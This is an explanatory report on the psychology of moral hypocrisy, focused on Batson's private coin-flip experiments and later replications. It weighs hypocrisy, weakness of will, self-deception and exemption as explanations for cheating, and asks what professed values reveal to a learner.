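# Moral hypocrisy and signaling: what professed values reveal about the people who profess them

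## What moral hypocrisy is, and what else can separate words from deeds

In social psychology, moral hypocrisy is the motive to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires. The definition comes from C. Daniel Batson, who began publishing experiments in the late 1990s on people who call one course of action fair and then take another. His definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of hypocrisy, which covers many kinds of failure to practice what one preaches. The subject matters beyond psychology because professed values, the moral standards a person states or endorses, are often the easiest evidence to get about what that person cares about. Hypocrisy is the best-known reason to distrust that evidence, but a gap between words and deeds can have other causes.

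In a simplified version of Batson's standard experiment, a student has to divide two tasks between herself and a stranger. One earns raffle tickets for a $30 gift certificate, and the other is dull and earns nothing. She says that a coin flip is the fair way to decide. She flips alone in a room, the coin comes up in the stranger's favor, and she takes the better task anyway. The stranger will think chance decided. In the actual experiment, far more of the people who flip end up with the better task than a fair coin would allow.

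A person who violates a standard of fairness she professes may never have held it and wanted only to look fair. She may also hold it but have given in to temptation, or have violated it without admitting that to herself. Or she might never have thought it applied to her in this situation. A learner, meaning any person or system that tries to work out her values from what she says and does, should draw a different conclusion in each case.

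### Four readings of the coin flip

If she only wanted to look fair, flipping the coin let her get credit for fairness without risking the raffle tickets. The learner should then treat her statement as almost no evidence about her, and expect her to act fairly only where somebody can check. Her statement is still good evidence about her audience. A learner who hears it from a hundred students can tell what people there approve of, even if all hundred are faking.

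Weakness of will is a different failure, which in this report means acting against a standard one sincerely holds because of temptation at the moment of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes the traditional idea as acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgment, meaning one's view of which option is better all things considered. Plato's Socrates denied that anyone could do this. *What in the world is weakness of will?* discusses the philosopher Richard Holton's rival account, in which the ordinary concept is about breaking a resolution. A smoker who admits that quitting would be best but has never resolved to quit acts against her better judgment without breaking a resolution. The student fits both accounts if she sincerely meant to abide by the coin when she tossed it.

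Batson and Thompson, in *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* (2001), call this pattern "overpowered integrity," in which people set out to be moral but drop the goal once they see what they would have to give up. On this reading, the student's words are good evidence of her values, and her deed mostly shows how much she wanted the raffle tickets. A learner should still attribute the standard to her, but predict that she will break it when following it requires a larger sacrifice. She might even be glad to let someone else toss the coin.

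According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2023), philosophers dispute nearly everything about self-deception, but it can be described generally as acquiring and keeping a belief against strong evidence, because of desires or emotions that favor the belief. In moral cases, a person keeps herself from noticing that her conduct falls short of her standard. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered two ways she can do this. She can misperceive her behavior as moral, or she can avoid comparing it with the standard. The student might tell herself that heads meant her all along, or she might not dwell on what the coin was for.

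Batson does not treat self-deception as an alternative to hypocrisy. In *Moral masquerades* (2008), he argues that nobody can fully reach the hypocrite's goal without it. The philosopher Joshua May draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue* (2017). He points out that participants in these experiments believe no one will know how they chose, so they could skip the coin altogether, yet they fiddle with it. May thinks that rationalizing in private makes sense only for someone who already cares about being moral, because a person who merely feared censure would have nothing to feel guilty about. He accepts that self-interest is also at work, and claims only that the experiments have not ruled out a real concern for the moral standard.

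Batson could answer with a distinction from his replies to critics of his 2016 book, published in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*. Borrowing from the psychologist Edward Deci and colleagues, he separates principles that people value as ends in themselves from principles they have absorbed only as a means to seeing themselves, and having others see them, as good. Someone with the second kind of principle could hate the thought of being a cheat and still not care whether the stranger got a fair chance. The dispute is therefore about whether wanting to think well of oneself counts as caring about morality. This matters less to a learner than one might expect, because on either view the standard has some influence on the student, who cannot knowingly break it. The learner should instead distrust the student's account of this particular coin flip. Batson's own example is John Dashwood in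 Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, who promises his dying father to look after his stepmother and half-sisters, then decides what to do for them and sincerely believes that he is keeping his word, though the reader can see that he is not.

*Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?* reports four studies, with 320 participants in all, that point toward impression management, which is acting to look good to other people, rather than self-deception. Participants were willing to let a coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result.

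The remaining possibility is that she never thought the rule bound her. Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, defends a version of this with a story about spilled groceries. Two people kneel to help pick them up at the same moment, and both see an expensive bracelet on the ground. Grabbing it would ignore the other person's equal claim, so a coin toss seems appropriate. If one of them had arrived earlier and seen it alone, she would be lucky and would owe no coin toss to whoever came next. The student looks more like the early arrival, since the stranger is out of sight and will never know that she made the choice. When she called the flip fair, she may have meant that it was the most admirable thing to do, without thinking she owed it to the stranger.

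Rai and Holyoak (2011) reach a similar conclusion in *The Rational Hypocrite* by studying argument. They propose that some apparent hypocrisy comes from people judging a weak argument differently, and that a charge of hypocrisy depends on how closely the new act resembles what the earlier standard covered. In their first experiment, people rated dissimilar actions as less hypocritical.

The exemption reading does not easily explain why the student flipped the coin, since someone who thinks a rule does not apply to her has no need to flip. Sie replies that calling a principle moral sways people even when they would not accept it in daily life, sometimes enough to make them deceive themselves. That may be so, but the exemption reading more easily fits a student who takes the better task without flipping the coin. Where that reading does fit, the learner has the right value with the wrong boundaries,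 and the remedy is to ask more questions. Sie cites findings that people predict their own conduct better when researchers ask them both what they would do in an ideal world and what they actually expect to do.

### Batson's two motives

Batson's article *What's Wrong with Morality?* (2011) contrasts moral hypocrisy with moral integrity, the motivation to actually be moral. *Moral Hypocrisy* (Batson and Collins, 2011) describes both as ultimate goals, which a person pursues for their own sake in a given situation, rather than instrumental goals, which are steps toward something else. A person with moral integrity upholds fairness because it is fair, whereas a person moved by moral hypocrisy upholds it when doing so is necessary to look fair. Moral integrity does not include giving the stranger the better task out of sympathy, which Batson counts as altruism, a separate motive.

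Because moral integrity and moral hypocrisy are defined by motive, a single act cannot show which one is behind it. A student who flips a coin, wins and takes the better task could have either motive. Batson also distrusts what people report about their own motives, so he compares how they behave with and without "wiggle room", his term for the chance to appear moral without having to be moral. Wiggle room should make people less fair if hypocrisy drives them, but not if integrity does.

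The comparison is a good test for integrity that holds up under temptation. It is less good at identifying hypocrisy, because a weak-willed person would also behave better without a way to evade the standard. It also depends on people agreeing about what is right. Batson says he chose the task-assignment problem because nearly all of his undergraduates named an equal chance as the moral answer, which let him measure their conduct against their own standard rather than his. Sie doubts this step because people may agree on an answer to a question about fairness without accepting an obligation.

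### What people ordinarily call hypocrisy

Everyday usage does not follow Batson's definition. Alicke, Gordon and Rose (2012), in *Hypocrisy*, gave short scenarios to 959 psychology students at a Midwestern American university and asked whether the person in each was a hypocrite. A different group of about 107 students read each version of a story. The table shows some of the answers.

| What varies | Scenario | Share who saw hypocrisy |
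|---|---|---|
| Deception | A teacher who smokes warns students against smoking | Admits smoking: 39%. Keeps quiet: 71%. Lies: 90% |
| Deception | A parent who drank and smoked cannabis at 17 forbids both to a son | Admits it: 57%. Keeps quiet: 54%. Lies: 69% |
| Weakness of will | An anti-drug campaigner with a back injury takes painkillers | Once, for the pain: 12%. Becomes addicted: 46%. Once, under pressure from friends: 64% |
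| Weakness of will | A priest who preaches against adultery gives in after months of resistance | Once: 83%. Long affair: 92% |
| Self-deception | An idle student criticizes other idle students | Knows he is idle: 90%. Believes he works hard: 74% |
| Self-deception | A man attracted to men is active in an anti-gay group | Knows he is gay: 72%. Has convinced himself he is not: 86% |
| Public statement | A student who thinks cheating is wrong cheats | Never voices the view: 48%. Silently looks down on cheaters: 91%. Tells everyone cheating is wrong: 96% |

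Some philosophers have held that hypocrisy requires an intent to deceive. These students mostly disagreed, although lying always made them more likely to see hypocrisy. They excused a single lapse under physical pain but did not excuse the priest at all. Self-deception made the idle student seem a little less hypocritical and the anti-gay activist more so. The cheating story is the most informative, because silent contempt for other cheaters counted against the cheater almost as much as preaching in public. Alicke and colleagues suggest that people object partly to an air of superiority.

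The study was exploratory. It did not correct for multiple comparisons, its students came from one region, and its stories often differed in several ways at once. The large differences are probably real, though. They mean that a learner who hears someone called a hypocrite cannot conclude that the person lacks the value in question, because people use the word for the weak-willed priest, the self-deceived activist and the calculating fraud.

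Several theorists count inconsistency as hypocrisy only when the public face is more virtuous than the private conduct, because they think people resent false signals. A false signal is an act or statement that leads others to credit the sender with a trait the sender lacks. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* (O'Connor, Effron and Lucas, 2020) tested the reverse case in seven experiments with 3,468 participants. Participants read about a worker in a "sin industry" such as tobacco who did good in secret. They judged him more hypocritical when he gave anonymously to an anti-smoking cause than to an anti-obesity cause, though neither gift could improve his image. They saw the anti-smoking gift as an attempt to clear his conscience, and judged it hypocritical when the attempt worked. O'Connor and colleagues conclude that feeling more virtuous than one deserves is enough for hypocrisy.

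That result counts against the word "only" in the rival theory but not against the rest of it, since false signals are one way of claiming unearned credit. It also makes the everyday concept of hypocrisy a closer fit for the student in the private room. She has no audience, but if the coin flip lets her feel fair, she has given herself credit she did not earn.

### Some research terms

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from small experiments. Batson's first coin-flip paper, *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), reports three studies with a total of 80 undergraduates. Judging how well such findings have held up requires a few technical terms.

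- An effect size says how large a difference is: *d* is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) within the groups, and *g* is the same figure with a correction for small samples.
- A meta-analysis pools the effect sizes of many studies into one estimate, usually giving precise studies more weight.
- Publication bias is the tendency of striking results to reach print more often than null ones, which makes the published average too high.
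- Preregistration means that researchers put their hypotheses and planned analyses on record before they see the data.
- In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and commits itself to publishing the study before anyone knows the result.

### The learner's problem

Calling a coin flip fair took the student no effort and didn't commit her to anything, and nobody could verify the remark at the time. Economists call such a message cheap talk. Much of what we know about other people's values comes from talk like this. A child hears about honesty far more often than she sees it tested, and a language model learns mainly from what people have written. A learner who ignored the talk would lose the standards of everyone who meant what they said but fell short, while one who took it at face value would believe the frauds too. Should a learner try to recover the values that people profess,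 or discount them as performance?

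## The private coin flip experiments

How much a learner should discount talk about fairness depends partly on how many people choose a fair procedure and then cheat at it. Batson's first coin-flip experiments suggested that most people who choose to flip a coin cheat when they lose. But those experiments were very small, and researchers who later used more participants, or who could see how the coin landed, found quite different rates of cheating.

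### Two tasks and a closed door

Each woman in the 1997 experiments thought she was helping with research on how rewards affect performance. This cover story gave the experimenters a reason to attach raffle tickets to only one of the two tasks. They asked her to decide which task she would do and which would go to another participant, who did not actually exist. They told her that she would never meet the other participant, who would not find out that anyone had made a choice. Then they left her alone behind a closed door.

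In the first study the experimenters did not mention morality. Batson reports that 16 of the 20 women gave themselves the better task, although only one said afterwards that this was moral. According to Sie, the women rated the morality of their choice on a scale from 1 to 9, and the average was 4.4 among those who took the better task and 8.4 among those who took the dull one. Most of the women evidently thought one choice was morally better, whether or not they felt obliged to make it.

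In the second study, the experimenters added a fair procedure. They told another 20 women that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and they supplied a coin in a sealed plastic wrapper for anyone who wanted to use it. Ten women flipped the coin, and nine of them took the better task. If all ten had abided by the coin, about five would have gotten the dull task. Of the ten who didn't flip it, nine also took the better task. In total, 18 of 20 took the better task, compared with 16 of 20 when nobody had mentioned fairness.

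The coin flip therefore did not help the stranger, but women who flipped and took the better task rated their decision as much more moral than did those who took it without flipping (7.11 versus 3.56).

In the third study, the remaining 40 women could either accept the experimenter's assignment of the tasks or make their own. They accepted it significantly more often when it gave them the better task. Someone who accepts an outside assignment because it is impartial should accept it just as readily when it goes against her. An advantage of this study is that nobody has to guess what happened to a hidden coin. However, a woman who turned down a bad assignment used an impartial procedure only when it suited her but told no lie, so the study can't reveal dishonesty.

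### From nine in ten to a cheating rate

Nobody saw how the ten coins landed in the second study, so we have to work out the amount of cheating from the total. A fair coin makes half of the flippers lose on average. Suppose that every winner keeps the better task, and that a share *c* of the losers takes it anyway. The share of all flippers who end up with the better task, *f*, is then

*f* = 1/2 + *c*/2, and so *c* = 2*f* − 1.

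With nine of ten, *f* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.8. A typical group of ten would have five losers, four of whom cheated. Some researchers subtract 50% from *f* and report the result, here 40%, as the share who cheated. That figure is a share of all flippers, including the winners, who had no reason to cheat.

Ten people are too few to measure the rate precisely. If all ten had been honest, nine or more would have won about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024), so some of them almost certainly cheated. But the 95% confidence interval for *f*, roughly the range of true values compatible with the result, runs from about 55.5% to 99.7%, so the share of losers who cheated could be anywhere from 11% to more than 99%.

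The formula also assumes that everyone who wins the flip takes the better task. If a few winners give it away, 2*f* − 1 underestimates the cheating. A participant who falsely says she flipped the coin is less of a problem, because the formula counts her as someone who would have taken the better task either way, which is about right.

A learner who hears only the reported result can use the same arithmetic. If a woman says the coin gave her the better task, the chance that she actually lost is *c*/(1 + *c*). At Batson's rate of 80%, that would be 44%. If she says she lost, the learner can believe her, since she has nothing to gain by inventing a loss.

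### Larger samples, and a camera in the booth

*Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* (Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange, 2019) reports three online versions of the experiment, with 1,151 American participants in all. The tasks were two sets of equally difficult arithmetic, one lasting 5 minutes and the other 20. In the first and third studies, participants could take the short task, take the long one, or flip their own coin and report the result. The experimenter could not check the result or know whether the participant even had a coin.

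In the first study, 101 of 218 participants chose the coin, and 69 of those 101 gave themselves the short task. In the third study, which was larger and preregistered, 242 of 607 chose the coin, and 168 of those 242 took the short task. The formula gives cheating rates of 37% and 39% among people who lost the flip. Pooling the two studies gives a rate of 38%, with a confidence interval from about 28% to 48%.

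That is less than half of Batson's rate, though well inside the interval around it. The two situations differ in reward and setting, among other things, but with ten flippers in one and 343 in the other, chance may account for much of the gap. The lower figure also changes the picture of how people typically respond to losing, since most of those who lost seem to have accepted 20 minutes of arithmetic when one false report would have cut it to five.

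A master's thesis from Michigan State University, *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy* (Defever, 2016), makes it possible to check the formula. Defever obtained Batson's original materials and used the same wording, but filmed participants in a sound-dampening booth. The coin's sides had different colors, so the recording showed who had won. The analysis covered 161 students. Some sat facing mirrors, which had no significant effect on how they divided the tasks.

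Of the 81 students who flipped, 57 took the better task, and 16 of those 57 had lost the flip. Defever does not state the total number of losers, but the average ratings given for winners, losers and all flippers are consistent only if 37 students lost, so 43% of losers cheated. The formula, applied to 57 of 81, gives a close estimate of 41%, even though three winners gave the better task to the stranger.

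The studies agree most closely on how far an observer can trust a reported win. In Defever's booth experiment, 28% of the flippers who ended up with the better task had cheated to get it, and Dong's pooled figures also imply 28%. Someone who flips a physical coin and says that chance favored her is therefore probably telling the truth, but an observer still has good reason for doubt.

### Draws that everyone loses

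Researchers can measure cheating directly, rather than infer it, by making sure that every participant loses. In their second study, Dong and colleagues replaced the participant's own coin with a computerized randomizer that always assigned the 20-minute task. They explained in advance that the computer would display an assignment and that participants would then have to start the task themselves, which made the opportunity to cheat plain. Of the 233 people who went on to a final choice, 205 started the 5-minute task instead. Because all 233 had been assigned the longer task, the cheating rate is 88%, and each person who cheated can be identified.

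More than twice as many losers cheated with the randomizer as with a real coin. Dong and colleagues raise two doubts about the randomizer. Participants may have suspected that the experimenters could see what they did, and they may not have believed that the draw was random. The first doubt makes the result more surprising, because people who feel watched should cheat less. The second could partly explain it, since someone who thinks the computer assigned her the long task without a random draw has less reason to respect the outcome. It may also matter that cheating with a coin meant reporting a flip that had not happened, whereas cheating with the randomizer only meant starting the other task.

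The studies also differed in who used the procedure. Only 22% of participants took the short task outright when a randomizer was on offer, compared with 45% and 53% in the coin studies. Some people who would otherwise have been openly selfish probably clicked on the randomizer because it took no effort. This can't explain the whole gap, though, because more people were willing to be selfish, one way or the other, when a computer did the drawing. Adding the participants who took the short task outright to the estimated share who would have taken it after losing gives 62% in the first study and 68% in the third, but 86% in the study with the randomizer.

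A more recent experiment found less cheating at a rigged draw. In *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 211 Chinese undergraduates to choose a fair way to divide two tasks, a picture-matching game and a set of math problems, with another student, who was again fictitious. The students could assign the tasks directly or press a key for a random draw, and 157 chose the draw. The options scrolled on the screen and always stopped at the math problems. The students then reported which task they would do, and 97 of the 157 (62%) reported the game.

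The 62% is an average over groups that behaved very differently, because Sun and colleagues were studying the effects of mood and mental effort. Before the draw, students looked at either neutral or upsetting pictures. Some then memorized easy strings, such as a row of threes, and others memorized difficult mixtures of letters and digits. To tire their self-control, the researchers had a third set do a Stroop task, naming the color of a printed word while ignoring its meaning.

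The students who saw neutral pictures and memorized easy strings are the closest to an ordinary group, and 12 of those 25 cheated. Among the others who saw neutral pictures, only 3 of the 28 who memorized difficult strings cheated, compared with 20 of the 27 who did the Stroop task. Around 80% of students who saw upsetting pictures cheated, whichever task they did.

Sun and colleagues suggest that people need spare mental capacity to justify cheating to themselves, and that students who were holding a difficult string in memory had none left. A simpler explanation is that a busy student copies down whatever number is on the screen. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the groups were small enough that the researchers call for larger, preregistered replications. The students also never had to do either task, so it is unclear how much the choice mattered to them.

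The table puts the studies side by side. The last column gives the share of losers who took the better task anyway.

| Study | Procedure | Chose the procedure | Then took the better task | Losers who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batson, 1997, second study | Coin, unobserved | 10 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 80% (inferred) |
| Defever | Coin, filmed | 81 of 161 | 57 of 81 | 43% (from recordings) |
| Dong and colleagues, first study | Own coin, unobserved | 101 of 218 | 69 of 101 | 37% (inferred) |
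| Dong and colleagues, third study | Own coin, unobserved | 242 of 607 | 168 of 242 | 39% (inferred) |
| Dong and colleagues, second study | Randomizer, always a loss | 236 of 326 | 205 of 233 | 88% (identified) |
| Sun and colleagues | Random draw, always a loss | 157 of 211 | 97 of 157 | 62% (identified) |

In each of the three larger samples with physical coins, about 40% of the people who lost the flip cheated. These samples are the best guide to what Batson would have found with more participants. Computerized draws produced more cheating on average, but the rate varied a great deal with the circumstances.

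### Do cheats give themselves credit for flipping?

In Batson's second study, the women who flipped the coin and took the better task rated the morality of their conduct at 7.11 on average, compared with 3.56 for the women who never flipped. This gap may not mean that people can cheat at a coin flip and still feel moral, because some of the flippers had won the better task fairly and had good reason to rate themselves highly. Their ratings could have raised the flippers' average even if every cheat rated herself as low as the women who never flipped.

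The original numbers do not quite rule this out. If five of the ten flippers won and all gave themselves the maximum of 9, while the four cheats rated themselves at 3.56, the average for the nine would be about 6.6, which is too low to match the reported average. With six winners and three cheats, the average could reach 7.2, which is high enough. A fair coin produces six or more wins in ten flips more than a third of the time.

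Batson, Elizabeth Thompson and Hubert Chen addressed the problem in 2002, in another paper called *Moral hypocrisy*. In their second study, they secretly watched the flips. According to Sie, colored labels on the coin were visible through a tiny opening in the paper covering a window. This let the researchers examine the cheats separately from the honest winners. The cheats rated the morality of their decision at 5.56, compared with 3.89 for people who took the better task without flipping. Batson and his coauthors concluded that honest winners did not account for the flippers' higher ratings.

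Defever's larger sample gives this conclusion much weaker support. Among students who took the better task, honest winners rated themselves at 7.71, cheats at 5.06 and those who never flipped at 4.32. The cheats again rated themselves higher than the non-flippers, but by 0.74 points rather than 1.67, and with only 16 cheats a difference that small could easily be chance. If the cheats had rated themselves as low as the non-flippers, about nine-tenths of the gap between flippers and non-flippers would have remained.

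The innocent explanation accounts for most of the gap in Defever's data, even though Batson's team had rejected it. Cheats may still get some comfort from having tossed the coin, but they seem to feel much less moral than people who won fairly, which suggests that many of them notice the difference.

The first study in the 2002 paper tested another explanation for the cheating, that participants falsified the flip because the experiment had not brought social standards clearly enough to mind. If so, making the standards more prominent should reduce the cheating, but *Moral hypocrisy* reports no support for the idea.

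Defever's participants read a statement saying that most people think a method like flipping a coin is the fairest. When asked afterwards for the most moral way to assign the tasks, 13 of the 16 cheats named either an even-handed method or giving the stranger the better task. The other three said that the decision was not a moral matter. About 71% of the whole sample gave one of the two unselfish answers, so the cheats professed an unselfish standard at least as often as everyone else. Knowing what a student called moral would not have helped a learner pick out the cheats.

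### Do people who call themselves moral flip more honestly?

Batson's team also had participants rate their own moral responsibility and found that the ratings did not predict moral action. Honest winners could have hidden a real link between responsibility and honesty, because a conscientious person who wins the flip takes the better task and looks the same as a cheat in the totals. But when Batson, Thompson and Chen observed the flips and could tell winners from losers, they found no support for this explanation. In *Moral masquerades*, Batson goes further and says that people who reported more moral responsibility showed signs of greater hypocrisy, not greater integrity.

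Dong and colleagues asked a similar question by measuring moral identity, or how important being moral is to a person. Participants read nine adjectives, such as fair, honest and kind, and rated statements such as "It would make me feel good to have these characteristics." The researchers treated the choice between the short task, the long task and the coin as public, because the experimenters would see it, and the use of the coin as private.

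In the preregistered study, people with a stronger moral identity were less likely to take the short task outright. Flattering feedback had a similar effect. Among participants told that their morality score was higher than that of around 90% of previous participants, 51% chose either the coin or the long task, compared with 43% of those told they were about average. Neither moral identity nor the feedback detectably changed what people reported after flipping.

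With the randomizer, however, moral identity did predict honesty. Each additional point on the seven-point scale raised the odds of accepting the long task by 53%. Dong and colleagues think that participants suspected the computer's record would expose them, and that moral identity therefore reflected a concern with appearances even here.

That reading is possible, but the studies don't establish it. In the preregistered coin study, the estimated increase in the odds was 12% per point, with a confidence interval from a 22% decrease to a 64% increase, a range that includes an effect as large as the one in the randomizer study. A real coin also makes an effect harder to detect because some people win the short task honestly, whereas everyone who took it with the randomizer had cheated. Moral identity might have the same modest influence in both situations and only be easier to see with the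 randomizer.

Self-descriptions are therefore better evidence of whether a person will choose to flip the coin than of what she will do if she loses. If they predict that private choice at all, they probably do so only weakly, and experiments in which half the participants win the flip are a poor way to detect the link.

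## What motive the coin flips reveal

In the larger samples, about 40% of the people who lost a physical coin flip took the better task anyway, but that figure leaves open why they did it. Batson thinks they wanted to look fair without giving anything up, and he draws a bleak conclusion about people in general. In *What's Wrong with Morality?* he reports considerable evidence for moral hypocrisy and very little for moral integrity. Laid out in steps, his argument goes roughly like this:

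1. People who choose to flip the coin want to appear fair.
2. When the coin goes against them, they take the better task anyway.
3. Anyone who wanted to be fair for its own sake would have abided by the coin.
4. A wish to appear fair at no cost explains the cheating better than weakness of will, a misunderstanding or pressure from the experimenter does.
5. People behave in the rest of moral life much as they do in this experiment.
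6. So moral integrity is rare.

The conclusion needs all five premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Do flippers want to appear fair?

Sie describes a version of the experiment in which the researchers told participants that the stranger would learn how they had made the decision. About 80% then flipped the coin, compared with half when the stranger would never know, yet the division of the tasks stayed the same. Someone who flips only because it is fair has no reason to do it more often when the stranger will hear about it.

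Tang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Proselfs More Deceptive and Hypocritical?*, isolated the wish to look fair by giving people no other reason to lie. They used a version of the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the recipient has to accept the result. Only the divider knew the total, and she could report a smaller one. With 14 units, for example, she could hand over 4 and either admit to having 14 or claim to have 8, which would make the split look even. She would keep 10 either way, so the lie could gain her only the recipient's good opinion.

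In the first experiment, with 147 people from a university campus in Beijing, the researchers told half the participants that recipients would eventually learn the true totals. A separate test sorted participants into "prosocials," who care about equal or joint outcomes, and "proselfs," who mostly try to maximize their own. Proselfs faked even splits more often when the truth would stay hidden and made openly uneven offers more often when it would come out, but the amount they gave away hardly changed. Prosocials lied less than proselfs, and about equally often in both conditions. In a second experiment, online with 445 people, some participants also expected an anonymous reviewer to rank their offers. When the truth was going to come out, people lied less if they expected a reviewer to see it, especially proselfs.

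These results support the first premise much more for some people than for others. They are also harder to apply to the standard coin flip, where the stranger never learns that anyone made a choice. The only possible audiences there are the experimenter, who could notice the opened coin wrapper, and the participant herself.

### Do they take the better task anyway?

This is false as a general statement about flippers. In the online studies by Dong and colleagues, about six in ten people who lost a real coin flip accepted the long task, 20 minutes of arithmetic. Between 32% and 38% of all participants either chose the long task outright or would have accepted it after losing.

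That third or so is the largest share of people who could have shown moral integrity. Some of them may have felt sympathy for their partner, which Batson counts as altruism. Others may have worried about getting caught, since workers on these platforms want high approval rates to get more paid work. Still others may have disliked typing a false report without caring whether the tasks were divided fairly. The figures are therefore consistent with integrity being either rare or fairly common.

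### Fooling oneself about the coin

If the flipper is trying to convince herself that she is fair, she needs a way to take the better task and still believe it. Batson borrows the philosopher Alfred Mele's idea of "ordinary self-deception," in which a desire affects how a person handles evidence. An unmarked coin makes this easy because she can decide after it lands that heads meant she would get the better task.

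In their 1999 paper *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues labeled the coin so that participants could not claim confusion about which side meant what. According to Sie, one side gave the better task to the participant and the other gave it to the stranger. The flips still came out unfairly, so the cheating does not depend on such confusion.

A cheat could also know how the coin landed but avoid comparing her conduct with her standard. Batson considers this less secure than misreading the coin, because any reminder could prompt the comparison, while a person who has convinced herself that she acted fairly can examine her conduct with pride.

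The second study in the 1999 paper used a mirror as the reminder. Psychologists often use mirrors to make people more aware of their own standards, and Diener and Wallbom found in 1976 that self-aware people cheated less on a test. Exactly half of the participants who flipped the coin while facing a mirror took the better task, and the flippers rated the morality of their decision at 8.80 out of 9. Of those who faced the mirror but did not flip, 62% took the better task.

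This result may not be reliable. Mirrors had no significant effect in Defever's sample of 161 students, and Sie notes that the groups in Batson's experiments were often very small. If ten people flip a coin and each has a 70% chance of ending up with the better task, about the rate in the larger studies, five or fewer will get it about 15% of the time even without a mirror.

Even a reliable mirror effect would fit several motives. A hypocrite who can't avoid comparing his behavior with his standards has to be fair in order to feel fair, while a weak-willed person may just need reminding of what she meant to do. A mirror might also make people feel watched.

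### When the standard moves instead

In the third study of the 1999 paper, the researchers did not mention moral standards before participants chose, and the mirror no longer made people act more fairly. Instead, participants adjusted their standards to fit their conduct and behaved less morally.

Sie reports that, among participants who faced a mirror without hearing about fairness, four said the most moral way to assign the tasks was to take the better one themselves, and five said there was no morally right way. Three favored a random method, and three said to give the better task to the other person. These answers add up to 15, although Sie puts the size of the group at 14. Only six participants gave an unselfish answer, compared with about 71% of Defever's sample, where everyone had read a statement recommending an even-handed method.

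Batson's team took this as more evidence of hypocrisy, since people who could not avoid the comparison seemed to have picked a standard that excused them. Sie suggests that the mirror may instead have made people think more honestly about what they owed a stranger. On this reading, the fairness rule was the experimenter's idea, and participants who had not heard it relied on the ordinary view that whoever gets to choose may choose what they like.

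Researchers could test the two interpretations by asking the same people what the stranger ought to do if the stranger were choosing. Someone who sincerely thinks the chooser may take the better task should allow the stranger to take it too. The third study included about 15 people and no such question, so it mostly shows that the professed standard was easy to change. That is a problem for a learner who asks someone for her values just after she has acted, because her answer may partly describe what she did.

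### Remembering a selfish choice as a generous one

People can also protect their self-image later by misremembering what they did. In *Selfish people misremember their actions and think they were more generous than they actually were*, Dolan (2020) describes five experiments by the Yale psychologist Ryan Carlson and colleagues, with a total of 3,190 participants. In the first, people divided money with anonymous strangers, answered some unrelated questions, and then tried to recall how much they had given. The stingier ones tended to recall giving more than they had, even though accurate answers earned a bonus.

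That pattern alone would not show a motive. Someone who gave nothing can only misremember in one direction, so ordinary forgetting could make stingy people look biased. The later experiments make this explanation less likely. In two of them, participants said beforehand what division they considered fair, and only those who gave less than their own standard remembered being more generous than they had been. In the last two, participants told to give small amounts remembered those amounts accurately, although ordinary forgetting should have affected them too.

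These memory studies provide better evidence of self-deception than the mirror studies do. The samples were much larger, and participants would have given up money by exaggerating their generosity to impress the researchers. But a person can cheat knowingly and later remember it as fairer than it was, so biased memory after the choice does not show that people deceive themselves when they flip the coin. Carlson also points out that most participants acted in line with their own standard and remembered their behavior correctly, and that the studies took place only in the United States and Switzerland.

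### A coin that nobody can rig

In *Moral hypocrisy* (2014), Jan-Erik Lönnqvist, Bernd Irlenbusch and Gari Walkowitz argue that the cheats cheat knowingly. They moved Batson's design into an economics laboratory, where participants in a dictator game could let a coin decide how to divide some money. According to a seminar abstract by Irlenbusch (2013), 26 of the 64 dictators chose to flip the coin, and all 26 ended up with the outcome that favored them.

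If all 26 had been honest, the chance of them all winning the flip would have been about 1 in 67 million. By the same arithmetic as for Batson's flippers, the estimated share of losers who cheated is 100%, and allowing for chance it was probably at least 74%. That is far above the 40% in the larger task studies, and luck cannot explain the difference. Cash may be more tempting than a shorter set of arithmetic problems, or the laboratory may have made people think of the decision as a game.

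In their third study, the coin was one that the dictators could not rig. Only 4 of 32 chose to use it.

This result counts against weakness of will as the explanation. If a dictator sincerely wants to be fair and knows that she might give in if she loses, she should welcome a coin that she can't rig, because it would keep her from giving in. If she doesn't foresee the temptation, she expects to obey whichever coin she flips, so she should be about equally willing to use either. She has no reason to prefer the coin that she can rig in either case. A hypocrite would prefer it because it lets her look fair and still keep the money.

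Temptation may also affect the choice of coin, which could explain why so few dictators chose the binding one. Agreeing to a binding flip means exchanging a sure gain for an even chance of it, and a weak-willed person might take the money instead. But temptation alone doesn't explain why 41% chose the nonbinding coin, because a person who intends to obey that coin gives up just as much by flipping it. It explains their choice only if they already sensed that they could get out of the result, and someone who flips for that reason is hard to distinguish from Batson's hypocrite.

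The comparison is between separate studies, and 32 people is a small sample. A different experiment, from Batson's own laboratory, suggests the opposite. As Sie describes it, participants could flip the coin themselves or let the experimenter flip it, and 80% of those who decided to use the coin let the experimenter flip it, which a hypocrite would not have done. *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* reports evidence for both hypocrisy and overpowered integrity, Batson and Thompson's term for this kind of weakness of will.

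The 80% is a share of the coin users, while the 4 of 32 is a share of all the dictators. If about half of Batson's participants used the coin, as in the original experiment, about 40% of all participants accepted a flip they could not rig, which is still around three times the share in the dictator game.

Batson and Thompson also told some participants that doing poorly on the dull task would bring mild but uncomfortable electric shocks. The share who let the experimenter flip the coin then fell to 25%, and half of this group simply took the better task. So temptation does affect which procedure people choose, as the weakness-of-will reply requires.

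Batson and Thompson concluded that setting morality aside whenever it requires a personal sacrifice is "tantamount to having no real principles at all," which seems too strong. A person who will risk losing some raffle tickets to be fair to a stranger, but will not risk shocks, has a principle with a limit. The hypocrisy account also makes it odd that so many people took the better task openly, when they could have flipped the coin in private, ignored the result and avoided both the shocks and the bad impression. Perhaps the shocks were enough of an excuse that they no longer felt they had to look fair.

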